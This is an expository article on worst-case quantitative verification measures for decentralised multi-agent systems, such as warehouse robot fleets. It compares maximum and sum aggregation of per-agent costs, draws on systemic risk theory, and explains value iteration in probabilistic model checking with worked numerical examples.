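# Worst-case quantitative verification measures for decentralised multi-agent systems

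## What does a worst-case measure of a multi-agent system report?

A decentralised multi-agent system is a set of agents that share an environment and act on their own observations, with no central controller. Robot teams, drone swarms, power grids and wireless networks can all be examples. A worst-case quantitative measure is a number that describes how badly such a system can behave. An analyst scores each agent's undesired behaviour, combines the scores (usually by taking the largest or the total), and searches for the circumstances that maximise the result. A value of 0.02 might mean that no robot in a fleet has more than a 2 per cent chance of hitting something, wherever the robots start and whatever the floor is like.

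No single paper defines this subject, which draws on probabilistic model checking (the automated analysis of systems that involve chance), control theory, reinforcement learning and statistics. These fields often use different terms for the same thing. For example, what control engineers call a disturbance may be called a move by "nature" in model checking. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) traces probabilistic model checking itself to logic, automata, optimisation and control, and lists warehouse logistics among the multi-agent uses where guarantees may be essential.

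### Agents and what they can see

Three robots carry shelves around a warehouse. Each robot is an agent, meaning that it takes in information and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that turns the information into an action, such as "stop if anything stands within a metre, otherwise continue to the packing station". No robot sees the whole floor. Each robot has a camera, a distance sensor and perhaps a radio, and its local observation is the information these provide at a given moment. Two robots approaching a blind corner from different aisles may each observe an empty aisle.

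One observation is often too little to act on, so *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines a local policy as a mapping from an agent's history of actions and observations to its next action, or to probabilities over next actions. For example, a robot that saw another robot turn into the next aisle ten seconds ago can slow down at the corner. The joint policy is the collection of local policies, one per agent. Execution is decentralised when every agent chooses its actions using only its own history. Engineers may still train the policies together, in a simulator where all information is available, before loading them onto separate machines.

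Usage varies on whether agents in a decentralised system may communicate. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls a system decentralised if its agents do not communicate and distributed if they do, but notes that the literature has no consensus on these terms. The definitions below cover both cases if we count a message from a neighbour as part of the receiver's observation.

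### Verdicts, numbers and averages

Classical verification gives a yes-or-no answer. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works for a neural network. The user specifies which inputs are of interest and which outputs are bad, and the verifier searches for an input of interest that produces a bad output. The answer is SAT (satisfiable) if one exists and UNSAT if none does. In the paper's toy example, a small network's output must always stay below 10. The input (2, −1) produces 11, so the answer is SAT and the requirement fails.

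UNSAT is a strong result because it proves that the network never breaks the rule. SAT is much less useful because it does not distinguish a network that breaks the rule almost everywhere from one that breaks it only in a rare case. Quantitative verification returns a number instead. Physical robots can nearly always crash, so it is more useful to know how probable a crash is, or how many crashes to expect. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical guarantee: a vehicle's control software can always stop the vehicle safely with probability at least 0.99, regardless of what other road users do.

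That guarantee is a worst-case one because it holds "regardless of what other road users do". An average-case evaluation would run the software many times on traffic situations drawn from some distribution and take the mean result. The mean depends on the chosen distribution, and rare problems barely change it. Corsi and colleagues found that adversarial inputs, small perturbations that push a trained agent into a wrong decision, can cluster in small regions of the input space where ordinary testing is unlikely to find them. Although few, these inputs had a major effect on safety. More testing can show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst run observed, but it can't prove that nothing worse exists.

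One weakness of worst-case figures is that a situation nobody expects to meet can determine the whole number. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists risk-sensitive criteria that fall between the average and the worst case, such as conditional value-at-risk, which is roughly the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes.

### Three models

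The simplest model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state after action a in state s. For a single robot, the state could be its cell on the floor and the action a direction of travel. On a slippery patch, the action "north" might move the robot north with probability 0.9 and leave it where it was with probability 0.1. Once the designer fixes a policy, only chance remains, and the probability of ever reaching a bad state, such as a crash, has a definite value. An analyst can also assume that an opponent chooses the actions and compute the highest crash probability the opponent can cause.

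In a concurrent stochastic game, several players choose actions at the same time without knowing each other's choices, and the joint action determines the probabilities of the next state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate this with two robots that start in diagonally opposite corners of a square grid, each heading for the other's corner. With probability q = 0.25, an obstacle deflects a robot into an adjacent direction, with equal chance to either side. On a 3×3 grid, if the south-west robot tries to go north while the north-east robot tries to go south-west, they collide in the central cell when the first slips to the north-east, which has probability q/2, and the second goes where it intended, which has probability 1 − q. The probability of this collision is 0.125 × 0.75, or about 0.094. A strategy in these games may depend on the full history of states, so both players see the whole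 grid.

The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, drops that assumption. Amato's definition has states, a set of actions for each agent, and transition probabilities that depend on the joint action. It adds a set of observations for each agent and a function for the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the resulting state. The agents never see the state. This model fits the warehouse most closely, and *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014) uses it for robot teams. Researchers mostly use Dec-POMDPs to search for good policies, with one reward that the whole team shares. In a verification problem, the policies already exist, and a separate cost for each agent replaces the shared reward.

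Any of the three can serve as a joint model, a single model of all the agents and their environment in which each state combines the states of every agent.

### What counts as bad behaviour

An agent cost is a non-negative number c_i(w) that measures how much undesired behaviour agent i shows in scenario w. A scenario is everything the designer does not fix and the worst case ranges over. Five kinds of cost are common:

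- A violation indicator is 1 if the agent ever breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. A robot that enters the area where people work scores 1, whether it stays for a second or an hour.
- A violation probability is the chance that the agent breaks the rule in a given scenario. If a robot with a worn wheel fails to reach its station without a crash in 3 per cent of runs, its cost in that scenario is 0.03.
- An accumulated cost adds up over time. Kushwaha and colleagues write it as the expected value of the sum of γ^t c(s_t, a_t) over all time steps t, where the discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later costs less weight. With a charge of 1 per crash and no discount, this is the expected number of crashes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues formulate a requirement of this type, that one robot can keep its expected number of crashes on the way to its goal at 1.5 or below, whatever the other robot does.
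- A margin is the amount by which an agent breaks a limit. If robots must stay 50 centimetres apart and one comes within 30 centimetres of another, the cost is 20. Limits on motor torque or a drone's altitude suit the same treatment.
- A share of inputs is the percentage of a neural network's possible inputs that lead to a violation, a quantity that *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) treats as a counting problem.

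The choice of measure matters because a robot that grazes a painted line and one that drives a metre past it have the same indicator but very different margins. A share of inputs gives every input equal weight, so it is not a probability of failure, though it is easily misread as one. A robot whose policy is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs may meet those inputs on every trip or never.

Collisions raise a further problem because they involve two agents. Garg and colleagues separate local safety properties, which an engineer can check from one agent's state (speed limits, distance from a wall), from global ones, which need the joint state (distance between robots, a connected radio network). To turn a global property into agent costs, someone has to decide which agents to assign the cost to. Assigning the cost of a collision to both robots counts one event twice in any total, while assigning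 it only to the robot at fault requires a rule for determining fault.

### What the worst case ranges over

A scenario may include the initial state, meaning where the robots, shelves and people are at the start. Garg and colleagues count a system as safe only if it stays within the permitted set from every permitted starting point. Their model of an agent also has a disturbance term, which can take any value in a stated set and represents wet floors, worn wheels and physics the model leaves out.

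Observations can also be wrong, because of noise or an attack on the sensors. The usual formalisation lets the policy's input lie anywhere within a small distance ε of the true observation.

Engineers estimate transition probabilities from data, so the true values are uncertain. He and Parker replace each exact probability with an interval and add an imaginary player, nature, who picks the values within the intervals that give the worst result. Each transition must either have probability zero throughout or have a strictly positive lower bound. Nature can therefore make an accident in the model more likely, but cannot add one that the modeller left out, however wide the intervals are.

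Finally, the scenario may include the other agents. In *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025), a robot does not know what the others will do next, so its safety check assumes the worst actions available to them. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) makes the milder assumption that every agent follows a policy that is optimal for its own task, and takes the worst case over combinations of such policies. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) combines uncertain transitions, partial observation and adversarial agents.

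A worst-case measure can still include probabilities. If the designer has good data that a wheel slips one time in ten, the model can treat the slip as random, and the cost c_i(w) averages over it. If nobody has measured the slip rate, the slip belongs in the scenario.

A worst-case measure depends on which agents are assumed to be hostile. In a two-robot example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed the probability with which the first robot can guarantee reaching its goal without a crash, whatever the second robot does. On grids with sides of 5, 10 and 20 cells, the results were 0.9116, 0.9392 and 0.9581, so the failure probabilities were about 0.088, 0.061 and 0.042. If the two robots cooperate, both reach their goals with probability 1 on any grid with a side of at least 4 cells, so the failure probability is zero.

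He and Parker kept the hostile robot and added uncertain probabilities. They also set a deadline, so that failure now includes running out of time. Subtracting their guaranteed success probabilities from 1 gives these failure probabilities for the first robot:

| Side of grid and deadline in steps | Exact transition probabilities | Each uncertain by ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
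| 12 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

An uncertainty of one percentage point in the inputs changes the result by four to ten points, because the worst case can include that error at every step. The effect is stronger in larger and more connected models, according to He and Parker. The deadline matters even more. Without one, failure becomes rarer as the grid grows because there is more room to dodge, but with a deadline equal to the grid's side length, failure becomes more common. A worst-case figure is nearly meaningless without its cost definition and list of scenarios.

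These figures also assume that the first robot follows its best possible strategy. A verifier that checks a particular policy already installed on the robot will find a failure probability at least as high.

### One number for the system, and a proof of it

A worst-case measure combines each agent's cost in each scenario into a single figure for the system. The maximum measure is the largest cost to any agent in any scenario, sup_w max_i c_i(w). The sum measure is the largest total cost in any scenario, sup_w Σ_i c_i(w). Here "sup" (supremum) means the least upper bound, which is the maximum whenever some scenario attains it. Suppose the only two scenarios are a dry floor, where the three warehouse robots have 0, 1 and 0 near-misses, and a wet floor, where they have 2, 3 and 1. The maximum measure is then 3 and the sum measure is 6.

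*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* defines a measure of the maximum type. The method first solves each agent's task separately to find that agent's optimal actions. Then, for each agent i, it builds a "worst-case MDP" in which all the agents form a coalition, a group that chooses its actions together, and use only those optimal actions to make the outcome as bad as possible for agent i. The system's measure is the worst result over all the agents. Robots that see only their own aisles could hardly coordinate this well against another robot, so the measure is conservative for a decentralised fleet.

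Analysts cannot compute the true measure exactly for most sizable systems, so they use a certificate, which is a proof or computed bound showing, either with certainty or with a stated confidence, that the true measure does not exceed a given value. A method is sound if it never certifies a value below the true one, though it may certify one that is too high or fail to reach an answer. Methods that work from sampled runs are sound only up to the stated confidence. Both kinds of certificate cover only the scenarios on the list.

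Conservatism is the gap between the certified bound and the true value. In an example from Corsi and colleagues, a small network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1. A simple method pushes these ranges through the network layer by layer and concludes that the output lies between −5 and 9, which proves that it never exceeds 10. The true range may well be narrower, because the method overestimates. If the true maximum were 4, the conservatism would be 9 − 4 = 5, and the method could not prove that the output is always below 5, even though it is.

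Designers sometimes accept conservatism deliberately. The safety filter that assumes the worst from every other robot occasionally forbids a harmless move. In exchange, if one robot finds an action that passes its own check, the safety condition holds for the whole system, whatever the others do. According to the paper, this conservatism should restrict robots mainly near unsafe states.

An analyst cannot tell from a certificate alone how conservative it is. If the certified upper bound on the failure probability is 0.3, the true maximum could be 0.29 or 0.001. If the analyst then finds a scenario in which some robot fails with probability 0.25, the true maximum must lie between 0.25 and 0.3, so the certified bound exceeds it by at most 0.05.

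## What changes when agents are combined by maximum or by sum?

Three delivery robots sometimes get stuck and need a human attendant. Suppose a robot's agent cost is the number of minutes of help it needs per shift, and the list of scenarios has only three entries:

| Scenario | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Largest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North aisle crowded | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| South aisle crowded | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
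| Weak radio signal | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The maximum measure is 5 and comes from the crowded north aisle. The sum measure is 7 and comes from the weak radio signal, where no robot does especially badly but all three need some help. Adding up each robot's worst result gives 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. No single shift reaches that total, because the robots do worst in different scenarios. Multiplying the maximum measure by the number of robots gives 15.

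Any system with n agents and non-negative costs produces these four numbers in the same order:

sup_w max_i c_i(w) ≤ sup_w Σ_i c_i(w) ≤ Σ_i sup_w c_i(w) ≤ n · sup_w max_i c_i(w)

The first inequality holds because costs are nonnegative, so the total in any scenario is at least any one agent's cost, and taking the supremum over scenarios preserves this. For the second, agent i's cost in any scenario is at most its worst cost, sup_w c_i(w). Adding these n bounds shows that the total in any scenario, and therefore its supremum, is at most the sum of the individual worst costs. The third holds because each of those n worst costs is at most the maximum measure.

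A proven upper bound on one measure therefore gives an upper bound on the other, though often a loose one. For example, a proof that none of three robots ever needs more than 5 minutes also proves that their total never exceeds 15 minutes, even if the true worst-case total is 7.

The two measures can also rank systems in opposite orders. If every robot in a second fleet needs 4 minutes of help in every scenario, that fleet's maximum measure is 4, better than the first fleet's 5, but its sum measure is 12, much worse than the first fleet's 7. An analyst who knew only the sum of the individual worst costs could not tell the fleets apart, because it is 12 for both.

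### Studying one agent at a time

With the maximum measure, an analyst can find each agent's worst case separately and then take the largest. In symbols,

sup_w max_i c_i(w) = max_i sup_w c_i(w)

Let L be the left side and R the right side. Every cost c_i(w) is at most agent i's worst cost, which is at most R, so L ≤ R. Each c_i(w) is also at most the largest cost in scenario w, which is at most L, so every agent's worst cost is at most L and R ≤ L. Hence L = R. In the table, both sides are the largest entry, whether one searches by row or by column.

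Unlike the maximum, the sum cannot generally be computed from the agents' separate worst cases. The sum measure uses one scenario for all the agents, whereas adding separate worst cases lets each agent have a different one. The two results agree only if some scenario brings every agent to its own worst cost at once, or as close to it as one likes. Adding the separate worst cases still gives a valid upper bound, as 12 is for 7 in the example.

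Existing methods rely on the exact exchange. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* uses it to work with a separate worst-case MDP for each agent. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train robot policies. The method gives each agent a danger score at each time step, which is positive when the agent is unsafe, and aims to keep the largest score over all agents and all future steps at or below zero. Swapping the two maxima gives each agent its own function, the largest danger score in its future, which it can estimate from its local observations. The exchange also lets the team agree on a cap for its task cost. Each agent works out the smallest cap at which it can stay safe, and the team needs only the largest of these numbers. Because neural networks estimate the functions,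 the method produces policies but does not certify that they are safe.

Even when the searches are separate, each may still require the joint model, because how long robot 1 is stuck may depend on where robots 2 and 3 go.

### When the costs are probabilities

Let p_i be the probability that agent i fails in a given scenario. The probability that at least one agent fails is at least the largest p_i, because any run in which agent i fails is a run in which some agent fails. By the union bound, it is at most the sum of the p_i. That sum is also the expected number of agents that fail, because each agent i adds p_i to the expected number, however the failures depend on one another.

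Taking the worst case over scenarios preserves both inequalities, so if the agent cost is a violation probability, the worst-case chance that at least one agent fails lies between the maximum measure and the sum measure.

The interval between the maximum and the sum can be wide. Suppose there are ten agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure. If they fail only when a power cut stops all of them, the chance that at least one fails is 1 per cent. If the failures are independent, it is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. If no two agents ever fail in the same run, it is 10 per cent. The expected number of failures is 0.1 in all three cases. A reader who takes a maximum of 1 per cent for the failure rate of the whole fleet can therefore underestimate that rate by as much as a factor of ten.

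The power cut and the failures that never coincide are the two extremes for costs of any kind. *Optimal transport and risk measurement for order statistics* (Lin, Sun and Wang, 2026) studies the largest of several random costs when the distribution of each is known but their dependence is not. The probability that the largest cost exceeds a threshold is as low as possible when all the costs rise and fall together, and as high as possible when the high values of different costs never occur together. The same two arrangements give these extremes at every threshold.

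In the ten-agent example, independence is close to the worst case. Kontorovich (2023), in *Decoupling Maximal Inequalities*, notes that the union bound can be tight for independent variables but is rather loose for strongly dependent ones. *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013) likewise finds little difference between its upper bounds for the independent and dependent cases. The union bound is close to the probability under independence only while the sum of the agents' failure probabilities is small. With 100 independent agents that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent, while the union bound is 100 per cent. Knowing something about the dependence can tighten the bound.

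### Why expectations behave differently

The exact exchange fails when an expectation replaces the worst case. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two robots gets stuck for one minute. Each robot's expected cost is half a minute, but one of them is always stuck, so the expected value of the larger cost is a full minute. The expected maximum can never be less than the largest expectation, because the larger cost is at least as large as either robot's cost in every run. For the ten agents, if failing costs 1 and not failing costs 0, the largest expected cost is 0.01, while the expected value of the largest cost is 0.096 if failures are independent.

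The worst case of a maximum is thus exactly the maximum of the agents' worst cases, and the expectation of a sum is exactly the sum of their expectations. Adding the agents' separate worst cases may overestimate the worst case of the sum, which is sound but wastes performance. Taking the largest of their separate expectations may underestimate the expected maximum, so it does not certify that maximum.

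*Maxitive monetary risk measures* (Zapata, 2022) limits which criteria less pessimistic than the worst case can still allow the exchange. A monetary risk measure turns a random loss into one number. It never decreases when the loss grows in every outcome, and adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to the number. It is "maxitive" if it has the exchange property, meaning that the risk of the larger of two losses always equals the larger of the two risks. Zapata proves that, under mild technical conditions, the only maxitive measure that depends on a loss's distribution alone is the maximum loss. This rules out expectations and conditional value-at-risk, for which evaluating the agents separately can understate the risk of the largest cost.

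Measures that treat particular outcomes differently are less restricted. Zapata also shows that a maxitive measure satisfying a continuity condition must be a penalised maximum loss, which subtracts a fixed, non-negative penalty from the loss in each outcome before taking the maximum. An analyst who finds a crowded north aisle implausible could subtract 2 minutes from every loss in that scenario. The first fleet's result would fall from 5 to 4, and the analyst could still compute it one robot at a time, but would have to defend the choice of 2. Even with penalties, as *Large deviations built on max-stability* (2019) notes, large gains in some states cannot compensate for losses in others.

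### The case for each measure

The best argument for the maximum measure is that good performance by the other agents does not undo harm to one agent or to the people near it. If each robot has a 5-minute limit, the maximum is the quantity to check. It also stays comparable between fleets of different sizes, and it does not change if an analyst attributes one collision to both robots involved.

The weakness of the maximum is that it depends only on the worst agent. A fleet of three robots in which one needs 4 minutes of help and the others need none gets the same score as a fleet in which all three need 4 minutes. A designer who halves the help needed by every robot except the worst one does not improve the score. In a large fleet, a single robot with a faulty sensor can determine the score despite years of engineering on the rest.

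The sum measures total harm, so it suits an operator who has to pay for every repair or a regulator who wants to limit the number of accidents. But it does not show how the harm is distributed. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013) make this objection about banks in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*. They point out that the total is the same whether one firm suffers a huge loss or every firm suffers an average one, although a regulator may well prefer one of these outcomes. Similarly, the sum is the same whether one robot needs twelve minutes of help or three robots need four minutes each.

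A second objection is that a plain sum of profits and losses lets one institution's profit cancel another's loss, as Hoffmann, Meyer-Brandis and Svindland (2018) point out in *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures*. Moallemi, quoted in Columbia Business School's *Unraveling systemic risk*, rejects this because a regulator cannot take money from healthy firms to subsidise failing ones. Summing agent costs avoids the problem because they cannot be negative, but summing raw safety margins does not. If one robot intrudes 20 centimetres into a forbidden zone and another stays 20 centimetres clear of it, the signed margins add up to zero.

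The sum also tends to grow with the number of agents, n. A fleet of 1,000 robots will normally need more help than a fleet of ten, even if each robot is just as reliable, so a fixed limit on the total becomes harder to meet. Dividing the sum by n corrects for this but dilutes individual failures. One robot that is certain to crash, among 1,000 that never do, raises the average by only about 0.001.

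The experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how reassuring an average can look. They trained a policy with 8 simulated agents and tested it with up to 512, keeping the density of agents constant. Their safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run:

| Number of agents | Safety rate | Unsafe agents per run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | about 0.06 |
| 128 | 99.6% | about 0.5 |
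| 512 | 99.5% | about 2.6 |

The rate hardly moves, while the number of unsafe agents grows roughly fortyfold. The chance of having at least one unsafe agent in a run could be almost anything. With 512 agents, it would be about 0.5 per cent if all of them became unsafe in the same few runs, and could reach 100 per cent if the failures were spread out. (These are averages over test runs, not worst cases, but a worst-case average over agents would dilute failures in the same way.)

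The sum also counts a collision twice if both robots are penalised for it. One remedy is to sum over pairs of robots instead. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies the union bound to pairs of agents when it checks learned communication policies. For three agents, adding the probabilities for the three pairs gives 0.12 per cent, close to the 0.10 per cent from the joint model.

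Counting pairs removes the duplicates, but the sum then grows faster with n because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so at about 0.03 per cent per pair the sum is about 1.35 per cent. This is above the paper's safety threshold of 1 per cent, although every pair is safe on its own. Counting each pair twice, once for each robot, would double the sum to about 2.7 per cent.

### Between the maximum and the sum

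The simplest compromise is to give agents different weights. A robot that carries acid might count five times as much as one that carries towels. Weights work with either measure, and a weighted maximum keeps the exact exchange because multiplying an agent's cost by a constant defines another agent cost. But weighting does not settle whether three mildly bad robots are worse than one very bad one, which is the main difference between the maximum and the sum.

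Another option is the k-th largest cost, which is close to scores that tolerate k violations. With k = 2, the measure ignores the worst robot in each scenario and uses the second-highest cost. This suits a fleet with a spare robot, but the ignored robot may do unlimited damage.

When the costs are random, the k-th largest is also harder to analyse than the maximum. Lin and colleagues give a bound for events with unknown dependence: the probability that at least k of them occur is at most the sum of their probabilities divided by k. For the ten agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that two or more fail is therefore at most 5 per cent. It is exactly 5 per cent if the agents fail in five fixed pairs and no two pairs ever fail together. If all ten agents always fail together, the chance is 1 per cent, and if they fail independently, it is about 0.4 per cent. Assuming independence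 gives nearly the upper limit for the chance of at least one failure, but less than a tenth of the upper limit for at least two.

Lin and colleagues apply their bounds to flight disruption records from eight US airports to work out how much shared reserve capacity the airports need. Assuming without evidence that disruptions are either independent or perfectly aligned can leave the reserve too small.

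A tail average over agents is the mean of the few highest losses in each outcome. It resembles conditional value-at-risk but averages over the worst agents instead of the worst outcomes. Almen and Dentcheva (2025), in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, define a family of measures that includes it. In each outcome, the analyst takes a weighted average of the agents' losses, using the permitted weights that make the average largest. If any non-negative weights that add up to 1 are permitted, all the weight goes to the worst agent and the result is the maximum. If only equal weights are permitted, the result is the ordinary mean, which is the sum divided by n. If no weight may exceed one half, the result is the mean of the two highest losses.

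Applied to the two robot fleets, with the worst case taken over scenarios, these options give:

| Measure | First fleet | Rival fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 5 | 4 |
| Mean of the two highest costs | 3 | 4 |
| Second-largest cost | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | 7 | 12 |

The rival fleet ranks better only under the maximum. Averaging in even one more robot reverses the ranking, because the first fleet never has two robots in serious trouble at once.

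Sometimes the right way to combine losses follows from how the system works. For a network that carries traffic from a source to a destination, Chen and colleagues suggest using the smallest reduction in total traffic that the damaged links make necessary. Two links in a row that each lose 3 units of capacity then count as a loss of 3, since the same traffic passes through both, while the same damage on two separate routes counts as a loss of 6. A plain sum gives 6 in both cases. This method requires a good model of the network, but it avoids double counting without an arbitrary rule for assigning the loss to one link.

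### Aggregating first or evaluating each agent first

The order in which an analyst combines agents and evaluates risk can matter. The analyst can first combine all agents' results in each scenario into one number, then evaluate the risk of that number across scenarios. Or the analyst can first evaluate each agent's risk across all scenarios, then combine those risks. Researchers who study systemic risk, the risk that a whole system such as a banking network collapses, have examined both orders in detail.

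Chen and colleagues start from axioms. If every loss grows, the risk must not fall. Multiplying all losses by a positive number must multiply the risk by the same number. Diversification must not increase the risk, which they express as two convexity conditions. They set the scale so that the risk is n when each of n firms is certain to lose 1.

The remaining axiom, preference consistency, concerns interactions between firms. It compares two patterns of losses by the risk each would have if it were certain to occur. If system X's pattern is at least as bad as system Y's in every scenario, then X as a whole must be at least as risky as Y.

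Chen and colleagues prove that a measure satisfies these axioms exactly when it applies an aggregation function within each scenario and then a single-firm risk measure to the results. The sum measure has this form because it adds the costs in each scenario and then takes the worst scenario. The maximum measure also has this form once it is multiplied by n to fit the scale convention. Hoffmann and colleagues obtain a similar decomposition without requiring convexity, and for general probability spaces instead of a finite list of scenarios. Their result again relies on preference consistency, which they call risk-antitonicity.

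The sum of individual worst costs does not satisfy preference consistency. Suppose a third fleet has robots that need 3, 2 and 2 minutes of help in every scenario. Its total is always 7, while the first fleet's totals are 6, 5 and 7, so the third fleet is at least as bad in every scenario. Yet the sum of individual worst costs is 7 for the third fleet and 12 for the first. This sum is a valid upper bound on total harm, but it can mislead when used to compare designs.

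Almen and Dentcheva nevertheless argue for evaluating each agent first in many distributed systems. Aggregating first requires everyone's losses in each scenario, which companies that share a power grid or a road may refuse to disclose. If each agent evaluates its own risk, it can keep the underlying data private and report much less. Their axioms for a system-wide measure are convexity, monotonicity, proportional scaling and a translation rule (adding the same constant to every agent's loss raises the risk in proportion to that constant). The axioms do not include preference consistency. They prove evaluating first preserves these four properties if the individual measures and the combining measure all have them.

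To spread risk fairly, they also give two ways of combining the individual risks that discourage leaving one agent much worse off than the others. One mixes the average risk with a tail average over agents. The other starts from the weighted average and adds a penalty for every agent whose risk is above it. Under the second method, with equal weights and a penalty factor of 1, the first robot fleet has individual worst costs of 5, 4 and 3, an average of 4 and an average excess of one third, so it scores 4.33. The rival scores 4. The two fleets tied under the plain sum, at 12 each, but the penalty favours the rival, even though it always needs more help in total. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) uses the same two forms, with error rates for different groups of people instead of agents' risks.

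Evaluating each agent's risk before combining the results discards information about whether failures coincide. If each individual measure depends only on the distribution of that agent's loss, the combined number is the same whether ten agents' failures always coincide or never do. Whether this is safe depends on how the individual risks are combined. Biagini, Fouque and colleagues (2015), in *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets*, recall that for a coherent risk measure, a standard class that includes the expectation, conditional value-at-risk and the worst case, the risk of a total is at most the sum of the individual risks. Adding the individual risks is therefore cautious if the aim is to limit total harm. Taking the largest of them can be too optimistic if the aim is to limit the largest loss in each run, except when each agent's risk is its worst case.

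Biagini and colleagues also distinguish measures by when capital is added. In banking, these measures give the amount of capital that would make the system acceptable. The capital can be added after the banks' losses are combined or given to each bank beforehand. Ararat and Feinstein (2025), in *Can Nash inform capital requirements?*, call the first kind of measure "insensitive" and the second "sensitive". In a third kind, the capital is held in a common fund and distributed once the scenario is known.

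This gives a practical meaning to all four numbers in the robot example. If one attendant can go wherever help is needed, the sum measure of 7 minutes per shift is enough in every scenario. If the operator has to reserve time for each robot in advance, the robots need 5, 4 and 3 minutes, or 12 in total. If every robot must get the same reserve, each gets the maximum measure of 5 minutes, for a total of 15. These figures assume that a robot's need for help does not depend on how quickly the others get theirs. Early help for one robot may prevent a queue behind it, just as giving a bank capital early may prevent losses from spreading, and the figures in the table would then change too.

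## How are the measures computed for finite probabilistic models?

A probabilistic model checker is a program that explores every state a finite model can reach and returns a number in answer to a precisely worded question. In *Verifying Team Formation Protocols with Probabilistic Model Checking*, Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied one to a protocol that five networked agents use to form teams for tasks. Earlier work had estimated the protocol's usual performance by simulation. Exploring every state also gives the best and worst performance the agents' choices could produce, even if some agents are hostile.

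### Value iteration

The standard method for a Markov decision process is value iteration. Suppose an analyst wants the highest probability that a robot ever crashes. The robot follows a fixed policy, which is part of the model, so the only choices left belong to the scenario. Let V_n(s) be the highest probability of a crash within n steps from state s. V_0 is 1 in crash states and 0 everywhere else. For every state that is not a crash, each round then computes

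V_{n+1}(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s, a)(s′) · V_n(s′)

In words, the program tries each choice a, averages last round's values over the possible next states, and keeps the largest average.

For example, let a robot drive down an aisle to a packing station. At every step the scenario makes the floor dry, so that the robot drives fast, or wet, so that it creeps forward:

| Floor | Crash | Reach the station | Still in the aisle |
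|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Wet | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The dry floor gives a value of 0.10 after one round. In the second round both choices give 0.14. From the third round on, the wet floor is worse, and the values rise through 0.176 and 0.208 towards 0.5. The limit is 0.5 because on a permanently wet floor the robot eventually either crashes or arrives, with equal probability.

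If the robot has a deadline of n steps, n rounds give the exact answer. Without a deadline the program has to stop somewhere, and most tools stop when two successive rounds differ by less than a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the example stops after 16 rounds at 0.418, well short of 0.5. The error under this rule can be arbitrarily large, as Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, point out. For a probability of harm the error is also in the dangerous direction, since the values approach the truth from below. So 0.418 is not a certificate. (For a probability of success, stopping early understates what the robot can achieve, which is safe.)

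The remedy is to run a second sequence that starts from 1 and decreases. In the example, it falls to 0.95, then 0.905, and after 44 rounds the two sequences are at 0.496 and 0.505. The upper sequence gives a valid certificate in every round, even if the program stops early.

The upper sequence can get stuck. If the scenario could also block the aisle indefinitely, the choice "block" would copy the value 1 from each round to the next, and the upper bound would never move. For Markov decision processes, researchers can remove such loops beforehand, but concurrent games are harder. One published method sometimes produced upper bounds below the true value, and a later one failed to converge on games with loops. Grobelna and colleagues give the first version that works for concurrent games.

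### When agents move at once

If two sides choose simultaneously, the value of each side's action depends on what the other does, so neither can simply take the action with the largest value. The model checker therefore solves a small game at every state in every round. It builds a matrix with a row for each action of one side and a column for each action of the other, and fills it with expected values from the previous round.

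The solution is usually a random mixture of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues use as their example, every fixed choice loses to another, but playing each with probability 1/3 guarantees an average result of 0. The program finds such mixtures by linear programming, computing the largest v for which some mixture of actions earns an average of at least v against every opposing action.

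Grobelna and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with a snowball fight. A player in hiding wants to get home dry, and the opponent has one snowball. Running into a throw loses. If the opponent throws while the player is hiding, the snowball is gone and the player wins. If the player runs while the opponent waits, the player gets home, makes no progress or falls and gets wet, each with probability 1/3. With V as the current estimate of the player's chance of winning, the matrix is:

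| | Throw | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 1/3 + V/3 |
| Hide | 1 | V |

At V = 0, running with probability 3/4 guarantees a win with probability 1/4 whatever the opponent does, so V becomes 0.25. The next two iterations give 0.357 and 0.413, and the limit is 0.5. A sequence that starts from V = 1 stays at 1, because hiding then counts as a certain win in both columns. This is also caused by the loop, since one player can hide and the other wait forever.

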